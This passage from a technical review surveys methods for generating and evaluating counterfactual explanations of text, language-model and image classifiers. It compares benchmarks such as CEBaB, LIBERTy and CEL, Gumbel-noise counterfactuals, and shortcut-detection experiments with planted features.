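3. Run the classifier on each, and adjust the share of blanked words to find the smallest that still works.
4. Stop when the classifier gives the target label. Otherwise, continue from the three most promising texts.

The edits flipped every prediction on film reviews and changed 17% of the words on average. On multiple-choice reading questions, they flipped 92% of predictions and changed 33% of the words. For film reviews, the share of words changed rose to 26% when the blanked-out words were chosen at random, and to 36% when the editor was not trained. The classifier and the distance measure stayed the same, so the size of a "minimal" edit depends partly on how well the editor works. Polyjuice, which Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2021, also uses a separate language model to write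 the candidates.

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, studied changes to concepts rather than words. They paid people to rewrite restaurant reviews as if one aspect of the visit had been different: the food, the service, the ambiance or the noise. For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter". They built a collection of 15,089 texts from 2,299 original reviews. While MiCE searches for an edit that flips the output, *CEBaB* starts with the edit and uses the difference $f(x') - f(x)$ between the model's outputs to measure how much the concept affects them. Most of the explanation methods they tested estimated this difference no better than a simple baseline, which picks another real review with the desired concept values.

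Hiring people to rewrite texts is expensive, so Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, used a language model instead. The prompt names the concept to change and the concepts to hold fixed. They also proposed matching, an approximation that is up to 1,000 times faster because it only retrieves the most similar existing text with the desired concept value. They trained an encoder for matching that places a review closest to its own counterfactuals, then to other reviews that agree on the concepts to hold fixed, and farther from texts in which the wrong concept has changed.

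They scored each method by its error in estimating the effects measured with CEBaB's human edits. Rewriting by language models had an average error of 0.28 to 0.32, compared with 0.52 for the matching method they trained and 0.59 for matching with ordinary encoders. Choosing a random review with the right value of the changed concept gave an error of 0.66.

That ranking did not hold on another benchmark. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human edits with texts from a structural causal model. The model's equations set the concepts, such as an applicant's gender, education and experience, and GPT-4o then writes a personal statement from those values, a persona and a template. To make a counterfactual, the researchers change one concept, update the concepts it affects, keep the persona and template, and have GPT-4o write the statement again. Across three such data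 sets and five explained models, rewriting by language models had an error of 0.55, compared with 0.34 for the best matching method. Rewriting correctly identified which of two changes affects the explained model more 49% of the time, about chance, compared with 74% for matching.

Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well on CEBaB because they imitate human editors, and human edits were the standard there. This is plausible, but matching may also have had an advantage on LIBERTy, where the candidates came from the same generator as the reference texts. The distance that did best on LIBERTy came from an encoder trained to predict the label. Gat and colleagues had tried a similar distance on CEBaB, where it did no better than random choice.

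LIBERTy's standard also combines the model's response to gender with its response to attributes that gender affects. In that data, gender affects an applicant's quality only through education, experience and similar attributes, so the counterfactual for a different gender has a different education too. If the model reacts to the education, the benchmark counts the reaction as an effect of gender, even if the model ignores every mention of gender. The lender's figure combined the effects of income and savings in the same way.

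### Models that edit their own inputs

A language model can also explain its own answer by writing the edit that would change it. Kalyvas and colleagues tested this on ten models from two families, LLaMA-3 (1 to 70 billion parameters) and Qwen-2.5 (1.5 to 72 billion). Each model had to label film reviews as positive or negative and, in a second task called e-SNLI, decide whether a statement follows from a short text. The model gives its answer, makes the smallest edit that should reverse it, and then classifies the edited text.

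In one illustration, the model wrongly answers that "An animal is running outside" implies that a dog is chasing a ball across a field. The model then changes "An animal" to "A cat", and its answer flips. The edit rightly counts as a success even though the first answer was wrong.

The study has three main scores. The first is the flip rate, which Kalyvas and colleagues treat as a measure of faithfulness. The second is closeness, defined as 1 minus the ratio of the edit distance to the length of the longer text. The third is the share of edits that fall within passages human annotators had marked as evidence for the label. The table compares the scores of the smallest and largest model in each family, averaged over three ways of prompting.

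| Task and family | Flip rate | Closeness | Edits within marked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, LLaMA | 4% → 89% | 0.70 → 0.89 | 33% → 50% |
| Film reviews, Qwen | 12% → 87% | 0.72 → 0.85 | 30% → 59% |
| e-SNLI, LLaMA | 20% → 88% | 0.75 → 0.78 | 26% → 51% |
| e-SNLI, Qwen | 51% → 94% | 0.73 → 0.76 | 34% → 50% |

With each doubling of model size, the flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points, the overlap with marked evidence rose by about 3 points, and closeness barely rose. Closeness means little on its own, since a model that returned the text unchanged would score a perfect 1. With one of the prompts, the smallest LLaMA model scored 0.83 for closeness on film reviews but flipped only 3.5% of its answers.

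Kalyvas and colleagues interpret the growing overlap as a sign that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their own predictions, but the score can't show this because it compares the edits with what people find relevant. A model that relied on a shortcut and edited exactly that shortcut would score badly. About half of even the largest models' edits fell outside the marked passages, which could reflect either clumsy editing or what the models actually use.

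With the plain prompt, the model just edits the text, as in the seven-word edit of the film review above. With the guided prompt, it first lists the words that caused its answer and may then change only those, which gives the three-word edit. A third prompt keeps the original answer in the conversation while the model writes the edit. The guided prompt had the best closeness in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and task, and the best overlap with human evidence in 15. The third prompt had the best flip rate in 12.

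Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that guidance makes explanations look better but makes them less faithful. Their figures support this only for some models. Guidance lowered the flip rate of the three largest Qwen models on both tasks, compared with the plain prompt. For the 72-billion-parameter model on film reviews, closeness rose from 0.78 to 0.89 and the flip rate fell from 94% to 83%. But guidance raised the flip rate in 11 of the 20 combinations, and for the two largest LLaMA models on film reviews, both closeness and the flip rate improved.

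### Valid or minimal

Nobody can search all possible texts for the nearest one that flips an answer, so we don't know how much shorter the edits in these results could have been. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by using small tables of data written out as text. A prompt might give a house's floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and ask whether it costs more than $1.5 million. The researchers collected the model's answer for all 1,600 possible houses in the data, so they could look up the true nearest house that flipped the answer. Two other tasks concerned people's incomes and heart disease.

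They measured distance as the average change per feature, with each change divided by the feature's range, so that 1 is the distance between opposite corners of the table. The excess distance is how much farther a valid counterfactual lies from the original than the nearest one does. Seven models, all from 2025 or earlier, wrote counterfactuals under two instructions. One asked for any revision that would change the answer. The other asked for the smallest, explained the distance, and told the model to land just across its own decision boundary. These are the results for OpenAI's o3:

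| Task | Valid, any change | Excess distance | Valid, smallest change | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 100% | 0.16 | 50% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 100% | 0.42 | 40% | 0.01 |
| Heart disease | 100% | 0.50 | 32% | 0.02 |

So validity and minimality trade off here, and the other six models show the same pattern. Without an instruction to make the smallest change, o3 often made changes so large that they were almost certain to be valid. When asked for a house above the price limit, it gave the largest house in the data 46% of the time. When asked for the smallest change, models mostly made changes too small to cross the boundary. They gave a nearest counterfactual in 15% of cases on average, up from 3% without the instruction.

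The choice of distance doesn't explain the failure. Mayne and colleagues repeated the house-price test on Llama 3.3 70B with the MAD-weighted L1, a scaled L2 and an embedding distance, and the trade-off remained under all three. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain it either, at least for the stronger models, since o3 picked the closest of four houses correctly in all 1,000 trials. An unstable boundary is also not the cause, because 91% of Llama's failed counterfactuals failed under all 50 rewordings of the income question.

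The model seems to make no attempt to predict its own behavior. In 30 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 70B, Mayne and colleagues found correct distance calculations but no point at which the model worked out how it would answer the revised question. It wrote as if some other model made the decision. When they told it to predict its own answers, validity rose only from 21% to 23%.

The largest models in the later study did much better, flipping around 90% of their answers when asked for minimal edits. The tasks probably account for much of the difference. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" crosses the boundary by a wide margin, which no one measured. A change in floor area has to clear a threshold that can be found only by observing the model's behaviour. The successful edits to film reviews may therefore be more like o3's enormous houses than like minimal counterfactuals.

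Results on medical questions are similar. *Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) asked six models for the smallest plausible change to a patient's case that would make a particular other answer correct. Only 228 of 900 attempts (25%) were valid. This test is stricter than a flip rate, because the new answer had to be the chosen one and an automated judge had to find the change plausible and limited. In one success, where the model could calculate the required change, MedGemma 27B doubled a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which doubles the heparin dose from 1,500 to 3,000 units. In one failure, GPT-4o mini changed the sex of a patient with inflamed bowels from male to female and then gave the same answer as before. MedGemma, the best of the six, answered 87% of the original questions correctly but produced valid counterfactuals for only 63%.

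### The same noise, a different model

The counterfactuals so far concern a model's answer to a different input. One can also ask what a model would have written if the model itself had been different. Running an altered model on the same prompt doesn't answer that question, because language models usually choose each word partly at random, so even two runs of the same model can differ.

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, separate the model from the luck of the draw. For each possible next token $w$, the model computes a logit $\ell(w)$ from the text so far. Add to each logit an independent random number $u_t(w)$ from a bell-like, lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution, and choose the token with the largest total:

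$$w_t = \arg\max_{w}\,\big[\ell(w) + u_t(w)\big]$$

This gives every token exactly the same probability as ordinary sampling. All the randomness is now in the numbers $u_t(w)$, which serve as background variables. To get a counterfactual, one changes the model, keeps these numbers fixed and generates the text again.

Suppose a model is about to name the city where the Louvre is, with logits of 3 for Paris and 1 for Rome. An engineer edits the model to represent the museum as being in Rome, and the logits become 1.5 for Paris and 2 for Rome. Whether the generated text changes depends on the noise used to sample it.

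| Noise (Paris, Rome) | Totals before the edit | Totals after the edit | City after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.9 | **3.2**, 1.9 | 1.7, **2.9** | Rome |
| 1.8, 0.4 | **4.8**, 1.4 | **3.3**, 2.4 | Paris |

The noise behind an existing text is unknown, but each token that appears must have had the largest total of logit and noise at its position. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore draw a total for that token, draw smaller totals for all the others, and subtract the logits. This gives one of many possible sets of noise values that could have produced the text, so a single text can have many counterfactuals.

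They used the method to test whether supposedly minimal changes to a model have minimal effects. The changes, made to GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8B, were rewriting a single fact, steering the internal representations towards honesty or from male to female, and instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. They had the original models continue the openings of 500 Wikipedia sentences unrelated to the changes, then regenerated the continuations with the changed models and the same noise. If a change had affected only its target, nearly all the continuations would have stayed the same.

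None of the changes was that clean. Rewriting one fact, about the Louvre or about where koalas live, changed the text least, with edit distances of 10% to 15% of the text. In one example, instruction tuning turned an Egyptian weightlifter into a squash player. The intended change did not always happen either. Of 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris, 55% placed it in Rome after the edit and the rest still placed it in Paris. When the city changed, other details often changed too. In one case, a museum founded in 1308 by Bernard le Gendre became a museum founded in 1108 by Pope Hadrian.

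These side effects are real, but edit distance probably exaggerates them. Each word depends on the words before it, so changing one early word can change the rest of the sentence, as Ravfogel and colleagues point out. The noise is also tied to positions in the text, so once the new version gains or loses a word, the old noise no longer lines up with the same parts of the sentence.

Holding the noise fixed requires choosing what counts as the noise, much as other notions of closeness require choosing a distance. Suppose the edit changes the model's probabilities from 70% for Paris, 20% for Rome and 10% for London to 50%, 40% and 10%. A program could sample a city by listing the cities with Paris first, assigning each in turn a segment of the interval from 0 to 1 as long as its probability, and picking the city whose segment contains a random number. If that number is 0.55, the program picks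 Paris before the edit. After the edit, it picks Rome if Rome is second on the list and London if London is second. Both orders give the same probabilities, so no experiment on the model's outputs can determine which counterfactual is right.

Ravfogel and colleagues prefer Gumbel noise because it doesn't depend on any such order. It is also counterfactually stable: one token replaces another only if the change raises the new token's probability relative to the old one's. Other mechanisms share this property, and Ravfogel and colleagues defend their choice partly by the long use of Gumbel noise in the study of human decisions. Chatzi and colleagues fixed the noise while changing words in the prompt, such as the name of a story's hero, and found that Gumbel noise kept the new text closer to the old than the single-draw method did. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses the recovered noise to control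 how closely a newly generated piece of student writing resembles a reference text.

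## Experiments that compare the notions of closeness

Researchers compare methods of generating counterfactuals by scoring the results, and the score often includes a distance measure. A search that minimizes pixel distance tends to do well on pixel distance, just as ECCCo did well on a score close to its own objective. Dembinsky and colleagues raise this circularity in their review. Many methods optimize closeness and plausibility when generating a counterfactual, so the same measures may no longer be a reliable check on the result.

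They also report that the choice of distance significantly affects the scores. The 25 publications they found on measuring the size of a change use L1, L2, Mahalanobis and cosine distances, among others. A ranking of methods can therefore change with the distance, as it did for the lender's three explanations.

### Scores that depend on a helper model

For images, researchers often supplement pixel distance with scores that rely on another network. One is LPIPS, the perceptual distance that Kelly and colleagues used on medical images. It compares the network's activity at several layers:

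$$d(x,x')=\sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{i,j}\big\|w_l\odot\big(\hat\phi_l(x)_{ij}-\hat\phi_l(x')_{ij}\big)\big\|_2^2$$

Here $\hat\phi_l(x)_{ij}$ is the vector of activations at position $(i,j)$ of layer $l$, scaled to length 1, and $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the layer's height and width. The weights $w_l$ are fitted to people's judgements of which of two altered images looks more like the original. Blurring a photograph looks like a large change to people although the pixel distance is small, and LPIPS is meant to assign it a large distance. But the helper network, not the classifier being explained, then determines whether adding a watermark counts as a small change.

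The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures realism by comparing two sets of images, here the originals and the counterfactuals. A network, usually one called Inception V3, turns every image into a feature vector, and the score compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the two sets:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|_2^2 + \mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2\sqrt{\Sigma_1\Sigma_2}\big)$$

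A lower FID is better. FID compares only whole sets of images, so it doesn't depend on which counterfactual belongs to which original. A method that shuffled the test photographs and returned each one as the counterfactual of another would score 0. A method that returned every photograph unchanged would also score 0, which suggests why faint noise can get a low FID.

Another check uses a second classifier, often called an oracle. Researchers train it on the same data as the explained classifier and count how often the two agree on the counterfactuals. They reason that a real change of class should change both classifiers' predictions, while adversarial noise usually affects only the network it was made for.

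*On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) tested such scores on three methods. The first applied the search of Wachter and colleagues to pixels. The second also moved the counterfactual towards a typical member of the target class. The third used a generative network that also classifies images, so it explained that network's decisions instead of those of the classifier used for the other two.

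In one example, a handwritten 7 was supposed to become a 9. A counterfactual that still looked like a 7 was about ten times as close to the original, by the sum of the L1 and L2 distances, as one that looked like a 9. The averages show the same problem. Lower is better for distance and FID, and higher is better for agreement.

| Images and score | Pixel search | Search with a pull towards the class | Generative network |
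|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: pixel distance | **16** | 43 | 99 |
| Digits: FID | **50** | 308 | 91 |
| Digits: agreement of a second classifier | 73% | 38% | **93%** |
| Faces: pixel distance | **147** | 344 | 684 |
| Faces: FID | 206 | 484 | **98** |
| Faces: agreement of a second classifier | 83% | 33% | **90%** |

On the digits, the pixel search scored better on FID than the generative network, although people find the target digit harder to recognize in the pixel search's images. On the faces, the generative network scored best. Hvilshøj and colleagues computed FID with a small network of the same design as the explained classifier because their images were too small for Inception V3. They expect the results to carry over but did not test this.

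Agreement between classifiers gave the more sensible ranking on both data sets, but its values depend heavily on the second classifier. Hvilshøj and colleagues rescaled the same digit images and trained a new second classifier for the new scale. Agreement on the pixel search's counterfactuals then fell from 73% to 48%, although the counterfactuals and the classifier they explained had not changed. Another score, which uses networks trained to compress and rebuild images, was better for an almost black image than for a recognizable 8, presumably because a black image is easy to rebuild.

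Hvilshøj and colleagues recommend reporting several scores together, especially one for realism and one for whether other classifiers also assign the new label. This makes it harder for faint noise to score well. But if a classifier has an unusual fault, a faithful counterfactual could score badly on both, because the image may not look realistic and other classifiers may not share the fault.

### Fourteen methods and no winner

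Tabular data avoid some of these problems because a change in a feature such as income can be measured without a network. In *CEL*, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) compared 14 methods on 18 data sets, using the same preprocessing and explained models throughout. They scored validity, distance, the share of features changed, and plausibility. To measure plausibility, they fitted a normalizing flow to the data, grouped by the explained model's predictions, and recorded how likely each counterfactual was under the flow.

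None of the methods was best on everything. Among those that explain single decisions of a classifier:

- CADEX, a search derived from adversarial examples, produced the closest counterfactuals, but they could lie in regions with little data. The same was true of the search of Wachter and colleagues.
- DiCE, which looks for several different counterfactuals at once, changed the fewest features.
- PPCEF, which searches with a normalizing flow, and C-CHVAE were almost always valid and did well on plausibility.
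- SACE, which adapts existing cases from the data, stayed close to the data but moved far from the original.

Methods that seek a single change for a whole population often failed. One of them, AReS, produced valid counterfactuals for only 17% of the people in a census data set.

The plausibility results partly reflect the circularity that Dembinsky and colleagues describe. PPCEF uses a normalizing flow to find probable inputs, and the benchmark also uses one to judge how probable they are. Two of the four people who developed PPCEF also worked on CEL. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence for PPCEF than a test with an unrelated measure would be, though this doesn't make it wrong.

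Furman and colleagues conclude that the choice of method should depend on the application. None of their scores measures whether a counterfactual changes the features the model uses, which is the most important property for someone who wants to understand the model. For the lender that looks only at income, a counterfactual that raises income alone would score better on distance and sparsity, while one that also raises savings would probably score better on plausibility. The scores would not show which of the two describes the lender's rule.

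Researchers have also used such scores as substitutes for people's judgements, usually without checking whether the two agree. Of the hundred or so methods published by 2021, only about a fifth had been tested with users, and nobody had established which distance best matches people's sense of a small change. Later studies have only partly filled this gap. Respondents in the survey by Williams and colleagues, for instance, preferred detail, which counts against the assumption that people want sparse explanations.

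More user studies would help designers write explanations that people can follow, but as Jacovi and Goldberg warn, people's opinions should not be used to test faithfulness. Dembinsky and colleagues cite evidence that people's ratings of the same explanation vary with the task and with their cultural background. They also cite evidence that people trust a prediction more readily when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation.

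### A small square on a large background

Hvilshøj and colleagues also tested whether counterfactuals recover the mechanism, using a data set called FakeMNIST. They took images of handwritten digits, gave them random labels, and coloured ten pixels in the top left corner according to the label. A classifier can predict these labels on new images only from the corner, so a faithful counterfactual changes the corner and leaves the digit unchanged.

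To check this, they trained one helper to read the corner and another to read the digit, then measured how much each helper's output changed between the original and the counterfactual. The generative network's counterfactuals changed the corner without affecting the digit helper's output. The other two methods also altered the digit and changed the corner less effectively. Pixel distance also ranked the generative network first, because the correct change involves only ten pixels. Because the shortcut is so small, this experiment can't show whether pixel distance misleads when the classifier uses a large feature.

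Bender and colleagues built a data set for that case in 2025. Each image in their Square data shows a small square on a plain background, and four numbers describe it: the brightness of the square, the brightness of the background, and the square's horizontal and vertical position. The correct label depends on whether the square is brighter than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, but in the training images the background's brightness correlates with the square's. The classifier came to rely on the background, which is easier to learn because it is larger and always in the same place.

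A simplified classifier shows why this is a hard case for pixel distance. Suppose the square covers a sixteenth of the image, and the classifier's score is 0.8 times the background's brightness plus 0.2 times the square's. The score must rise by 0.1 to change the label.

| Change | Average change per pixel (L1) | Total change in the two brightness values |
|---|---|---|
| Square brighter by 0.5 | **0.031** | 0.5 |
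| Background brighter by 0.125 | 0.117 | **0.125** |

If we measure distance in pixels, changing the square is nearly four times as close as changing the background, although the background has four times the weight in the classifier's score. Under L2, the nearest flip changes both, but brightens the square nearly four times as much as the background. If we measure distance in the named properties, the nearest flip changes only the background. This favours attribute distance, but only because the list of properties happens to include the right one and puts both brightness values on the same scale.

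### How four methods did

Bender and colleagues compared their own method, the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), with DiME, a faster variant called FastDiME, and ACE. All four use a diffusion model to keep images realistic. ACE also penalizes the L1 and L2 pixel distance from the original image, then resets parts of the result to their original pixels.

SCE combines four mechanisms:

1. It passes the image and the gradients through the diffusion model.
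2. It trains a copy of the classifier to give similar outputs with smoother gradients, and follows the copy's gradients instead of the original's.
3. It applies an L1 penalty, and resets parts of the image to their original pixels after every step.
4. When it looks for another counterfactual for the same image, a "lock" prevents it from repeating the earlier change.

The search stops when the original classifier changes its label, so the smoothed copy guides the search but doesn't decide when it has succeeded.

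Besides the flip rate, Bender and colleagues used five scores, which they computed only on images that flipped. The dominant rate comes closest to measuring recovery of the mechanism:

$$\mathrm{DR} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}}}{R_{\text{true}}}$$

$R_{\text{true}}$ is how often the dominant feature outweighs its competitor in the classifier, and $R_{\text{actual}}$ is how often the counterfactuals change the dominant feature. If the background outweighed the square 90% of the time but only 45% of the counterfactuals changed the background, the dominant rate would be 45/90, or 50%. The best value is about 100%. A higher value means the counterfactuals overstate the classifier's reliance on the dominant feature.

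The non-adversarial rate is the share of flips that also change the label given by a new network, which Bender and colleagues trained from a different random start to imitate the original. To calculate sparsity, they divide the average change in all attributes except the most changed one by the largest change, then subtract the result from 1. If the four attributes changed by 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, sparsity would be 92%. Diversity is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the attribute changes in two counterfactuals for the same image.

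Gain measures how much the counterfactuals help to repair the classifier. A simulated user who knows the correct answers looks at each counterfactual and supplies corrected training data, and the classifier is then retrained. Gain is the percentage by which retraining reduces the classifier's errors on data without the shortcut. For example, an improvement in accuracy from 50% to 90% is a gain of 80%.

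These are the results on the Square images, in percent:

| Method | Flip rate | Dominant rate | Sparsity | Non-adversarial | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 3.4 | 36.7 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| DiME | 31.9 | 0.0 | 92.0 | 28.4 | 9.3 |
| FastDiME | 24.0 | 7.4 | 87.9 | 36.7 | −3.3 |
| SCE | 100.0 | 103.9 | 95.4 | 96.1 | 93.4 |

SCE changed the background about as often as the classifier's reliance on it warranted, while the other methods changed it far less often. ACE's perfect non-adversarial rate means little because it covers only the 3.4% of images whose classification ACE managed to flip.

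DiME's changes were sparse, meaning that most of the change was in a single property, but that property was never the background. A counterfactual can therefore be valid, sparse and produced by a realistic generator while missing the feature that the classifier mainly uses. The sparsity score is also a ratio, so a barely visible change can score the same as an obvious one.

### Copyright tags and hospital slides

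The other planted shortcuts were closer to real problems. Bender and colleagues added a copyright tag to the bottom right corner of celebrity photographs so that it correlated with smiling, like the watermark in the earlier example. They trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on these images, and another ResNet-18 on microscope images of tissue in which all the malignant samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another. Each cell below gives the flip rate, the dominant rate and the gain, in percent.

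| Method | Tagged faces, ResNet-18 | Tagged faces, vision transformer | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0, 70.0, 37.8 | 59.0, 100.0, 16.0 | 56.5, 12.8, 7.0 |
| DiME | 88.5, 74.7, 3.0 | 90.0, 87.5, −0.4 | 93.0, 2.1, −3.8 |
| FastDiME | 57.5, 86.6, 8.3 | 75.0, 91.7, 0.2 | 77.5, 64.5, 16.3 |
| SCE | 94.0, 81.7, 69.6 | 66.5, 100.0, 30.9 | 53.0, 64.8, 22.0 |

SCE's advantage in finding the dominant feature largely disappears here. FastDiME had a higher dominant rate than SCE on the ResNet-18 faces, and ACE matched SCE on the transformer. On the slides, FastDiME's dominant rate was about the same as SCE's, but it flipped the model's prediction on many more of them. The large differences on Square are probably due in large part to the design of that data set, which has a small square and a large background.

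SCE still had the highest gain in every case. DiME's results show that a high dominant rate doesn't guarantee a high gain. On the ResNet-18 faces, its dominant rate was 74.7% but its gain was only 3.0%, and only 12.4% of its flips also worked on the imitating network. A likely explanation is that many of its changes were in the right place but were too faint or too peculiar to that classifier to contribute to the gain. If so, the location of a change isn't enough to tell whether it is useful, because faint noise over the tag and a redrawn tag are in the same place.

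An advantage of gain is that an explanation doesn't score higher for looking convincing. A drawback is that gain also rises with realism and variety, which make counterfactuals better training images whether or not they are better explanations. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, which shares an author with the 2025 experiments, has since compared the retraining procedure with four other repair methods when data were scarce and the shortcut was also present in the validation images. The procedure improved classifiers the most consistently and was the only method that didn't need labels showing which images contain the shortcut.

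SCE also produced suggestive results on photographs without a planted shortcut. To switch a classifier's label between "blond" and "not blond", it changed hair colour in some counterfactuals and features associated with gender in others. Bender and colleagues conclude that the classifier uses gender as a shortcut. This is plausible because hair colour and gender correlate strongly in these photographs, but it can't be checked because the classifier's actual mechanism is unknown.

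### Taking the method apart

To find out which mechanisms matter, Bender and colleagues removed them from SCE one at a time and repeated the Square experiment:

| Removed | Flip rate | Dominant rate | Sparsity | Non-adversarial | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100.0 | 103.9 | 95.4 | 96.1 | 93.4 |
| Diffusion model | 48.5 | 55.1 | 88.8 | 41.4 | 32.8 |
| L1 penalty and resetting | 100.0 | 25.8 | 61.7 | 93.6 | 68.7 |
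| Smoothing | 2.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Lock | 98.0 | 90.5 | 94.0 | 89.0 | 89.9 |

Removing the L1 penalty and the resetting comes nearest to a test of closeness, since both keep the counterfactual close to the original. Every image still flipped, and nearly all the flips still worked on the imitating network, but the dominant rate fell by three quarters. This is good evidence that requiring some form of closeness helps to recover the mechanism, and that validity and realism alone are not enough.

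Surprisingly, the L1 penalty on pixels made SCE favour the large background. The simplified classifier suggested that the penalty should favour the small square, and Bender and colleagues made the background large partly to expose such a bias. Perhaps the smoothed copy responds mainly to the background, so that its gradients already point there and the penalty only suppresses everything else. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

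It also doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the resetting. In pixels, the lock works through the same resetting, so removing the resetting also weakened the lock, and diversity fell from 95.5% to 6.5%. The weaker lock probably isn't the main reason for the lower dominant rate, because removing only the lock reduced diversity almost as much but left the dominant rate at 90.5%.

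Without smoothing, SCE flipped only 2% of the images. Bender and colleagues attribute such failures to plateaus and local minima, where the classifier's output gives the search no useful direction. ACE, which has a similar L1 penalty and no smoothing, flipped 3.4%. ACE therefore probably did poorly on Square because its search failed, so the result is weak evidence about its distance measure.

### Distance or search?

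These experiments can't rank the notions of closeness, because the methods differ in how they search as well as in how they define closeness. The methods also cover a narrow range, since all four combine a diffusion model with some way of staying near the original image, and none measures closeness in the classifier's representation or in a causal model.

SCE's smoothed copy is a helper model, and the experiment with a randomly weighted classifier showed how much a helper can contribute to an image. The risk is different for SCE because the copy learns from the explained classifier, which also has to confirm every flip. But smoothing deliberately removes local irregularities, so SCE is unlikely to explain a single strange decision if one of those irregularities caused it. It is better suited to a developer looking for a shortcut that affects thousands of images.

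The non-adversarial rate builds in the same preference. Bender and colleagues treat it as a measure of fidelity to the model, but Dembinsky and colleagues list agreement across models mainly under plausibility. They doubt that it is very informative, because different models can learn different but equally valid reasons for the same prediction. The imitating network gives a better test than an ordinary second classifier, since it learns from the original's outputs and can pick up its shortcuts. The rate still penalizes any feature peculiar to one set of weights, even if the explained classifier uses it. SCE may also have an advantage on this rate, because it searches one imitation of the classifier and the rate is computed with another.

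The Square data would allow a cleaner experiment. Four numbers describe each image, so a researcher could take 20 values of each number, generate and classify all 160,000 combinations, and look up the nearest flip under each distance. Mayne and colleagues did much the same with 1,600 houses. With every image classified, no search could fail and no generator or smoothed copy would be needed, so any difference in the dominant rate would come from the distance alone. The result would apply only to flips among realistic images, because the grid would contain no adversarial noise.

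### Newer tests with a known answer

Planted features help only if the researcher knows what the classifier learned, which may differ from what the data would justify. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish these two kinds of ground truth in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. A Square counterfactual that changes only the background is faithful to the classifier but would be wrong if judged by the data.

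To find out what the model uses, they remove one component of the input at a time and record the change in the model's output:

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

Here $S_j$ is a component such as a bird's wings, and $x \setminus S_j$ is the same input without it. Because the data are synthetic, they can remove a component without leaving a hole or blur that might affect the model. They did this for images, tables and time series, and found significant limitations in nine widely used explanation methods. All nine were feature attribution methods, so the study has no results for counterfactuals.

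The same measurements could be used to test counterfactuals, by checking whether the component that changes has a large $g_j$. Redundant features would need special care. If a lender accepts anyone with an income or savings of at least £40,000, removing either one makes no difference to an applicant who has both. Each would therefore get a value of 0, even though a counterfactual that leads to refusal has to change both.

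*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) tests counterfactuals on a known shortcut in classifiers that detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The study varied how strongly effusion correlated in the training data with whether the patient was standing or lying down. A causal image model then generated counterfactual X-rays, which revealed whether a classifier was relying on the patient's position.

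Under the strongest correlation, the change rate, the study's measure of reliance on the shortcut, was 0.593. Adding counterfactual X-rays to the training data reduced it to 0.115, close to the level without any bias. Neither duplicating the rarer combinations of view and disease nor applying standard alterations such as cropping and rotating achieved this.

This is good evidence that causal counterfactuals can expose a shortcut if someone already suspects it. The researcher chooses the feature to change, whereas a search for the nearest flip is supposed to find that feature. The causal graph also matters. The study describes a second model in which severe effusion makes the patient more likely to be lying down, since very ill patients are less mobile. If we add effusion to an X-ray in that model and let the view change as a result, the counterfactual may not show whether a classifier relies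 on the effusion or the view.
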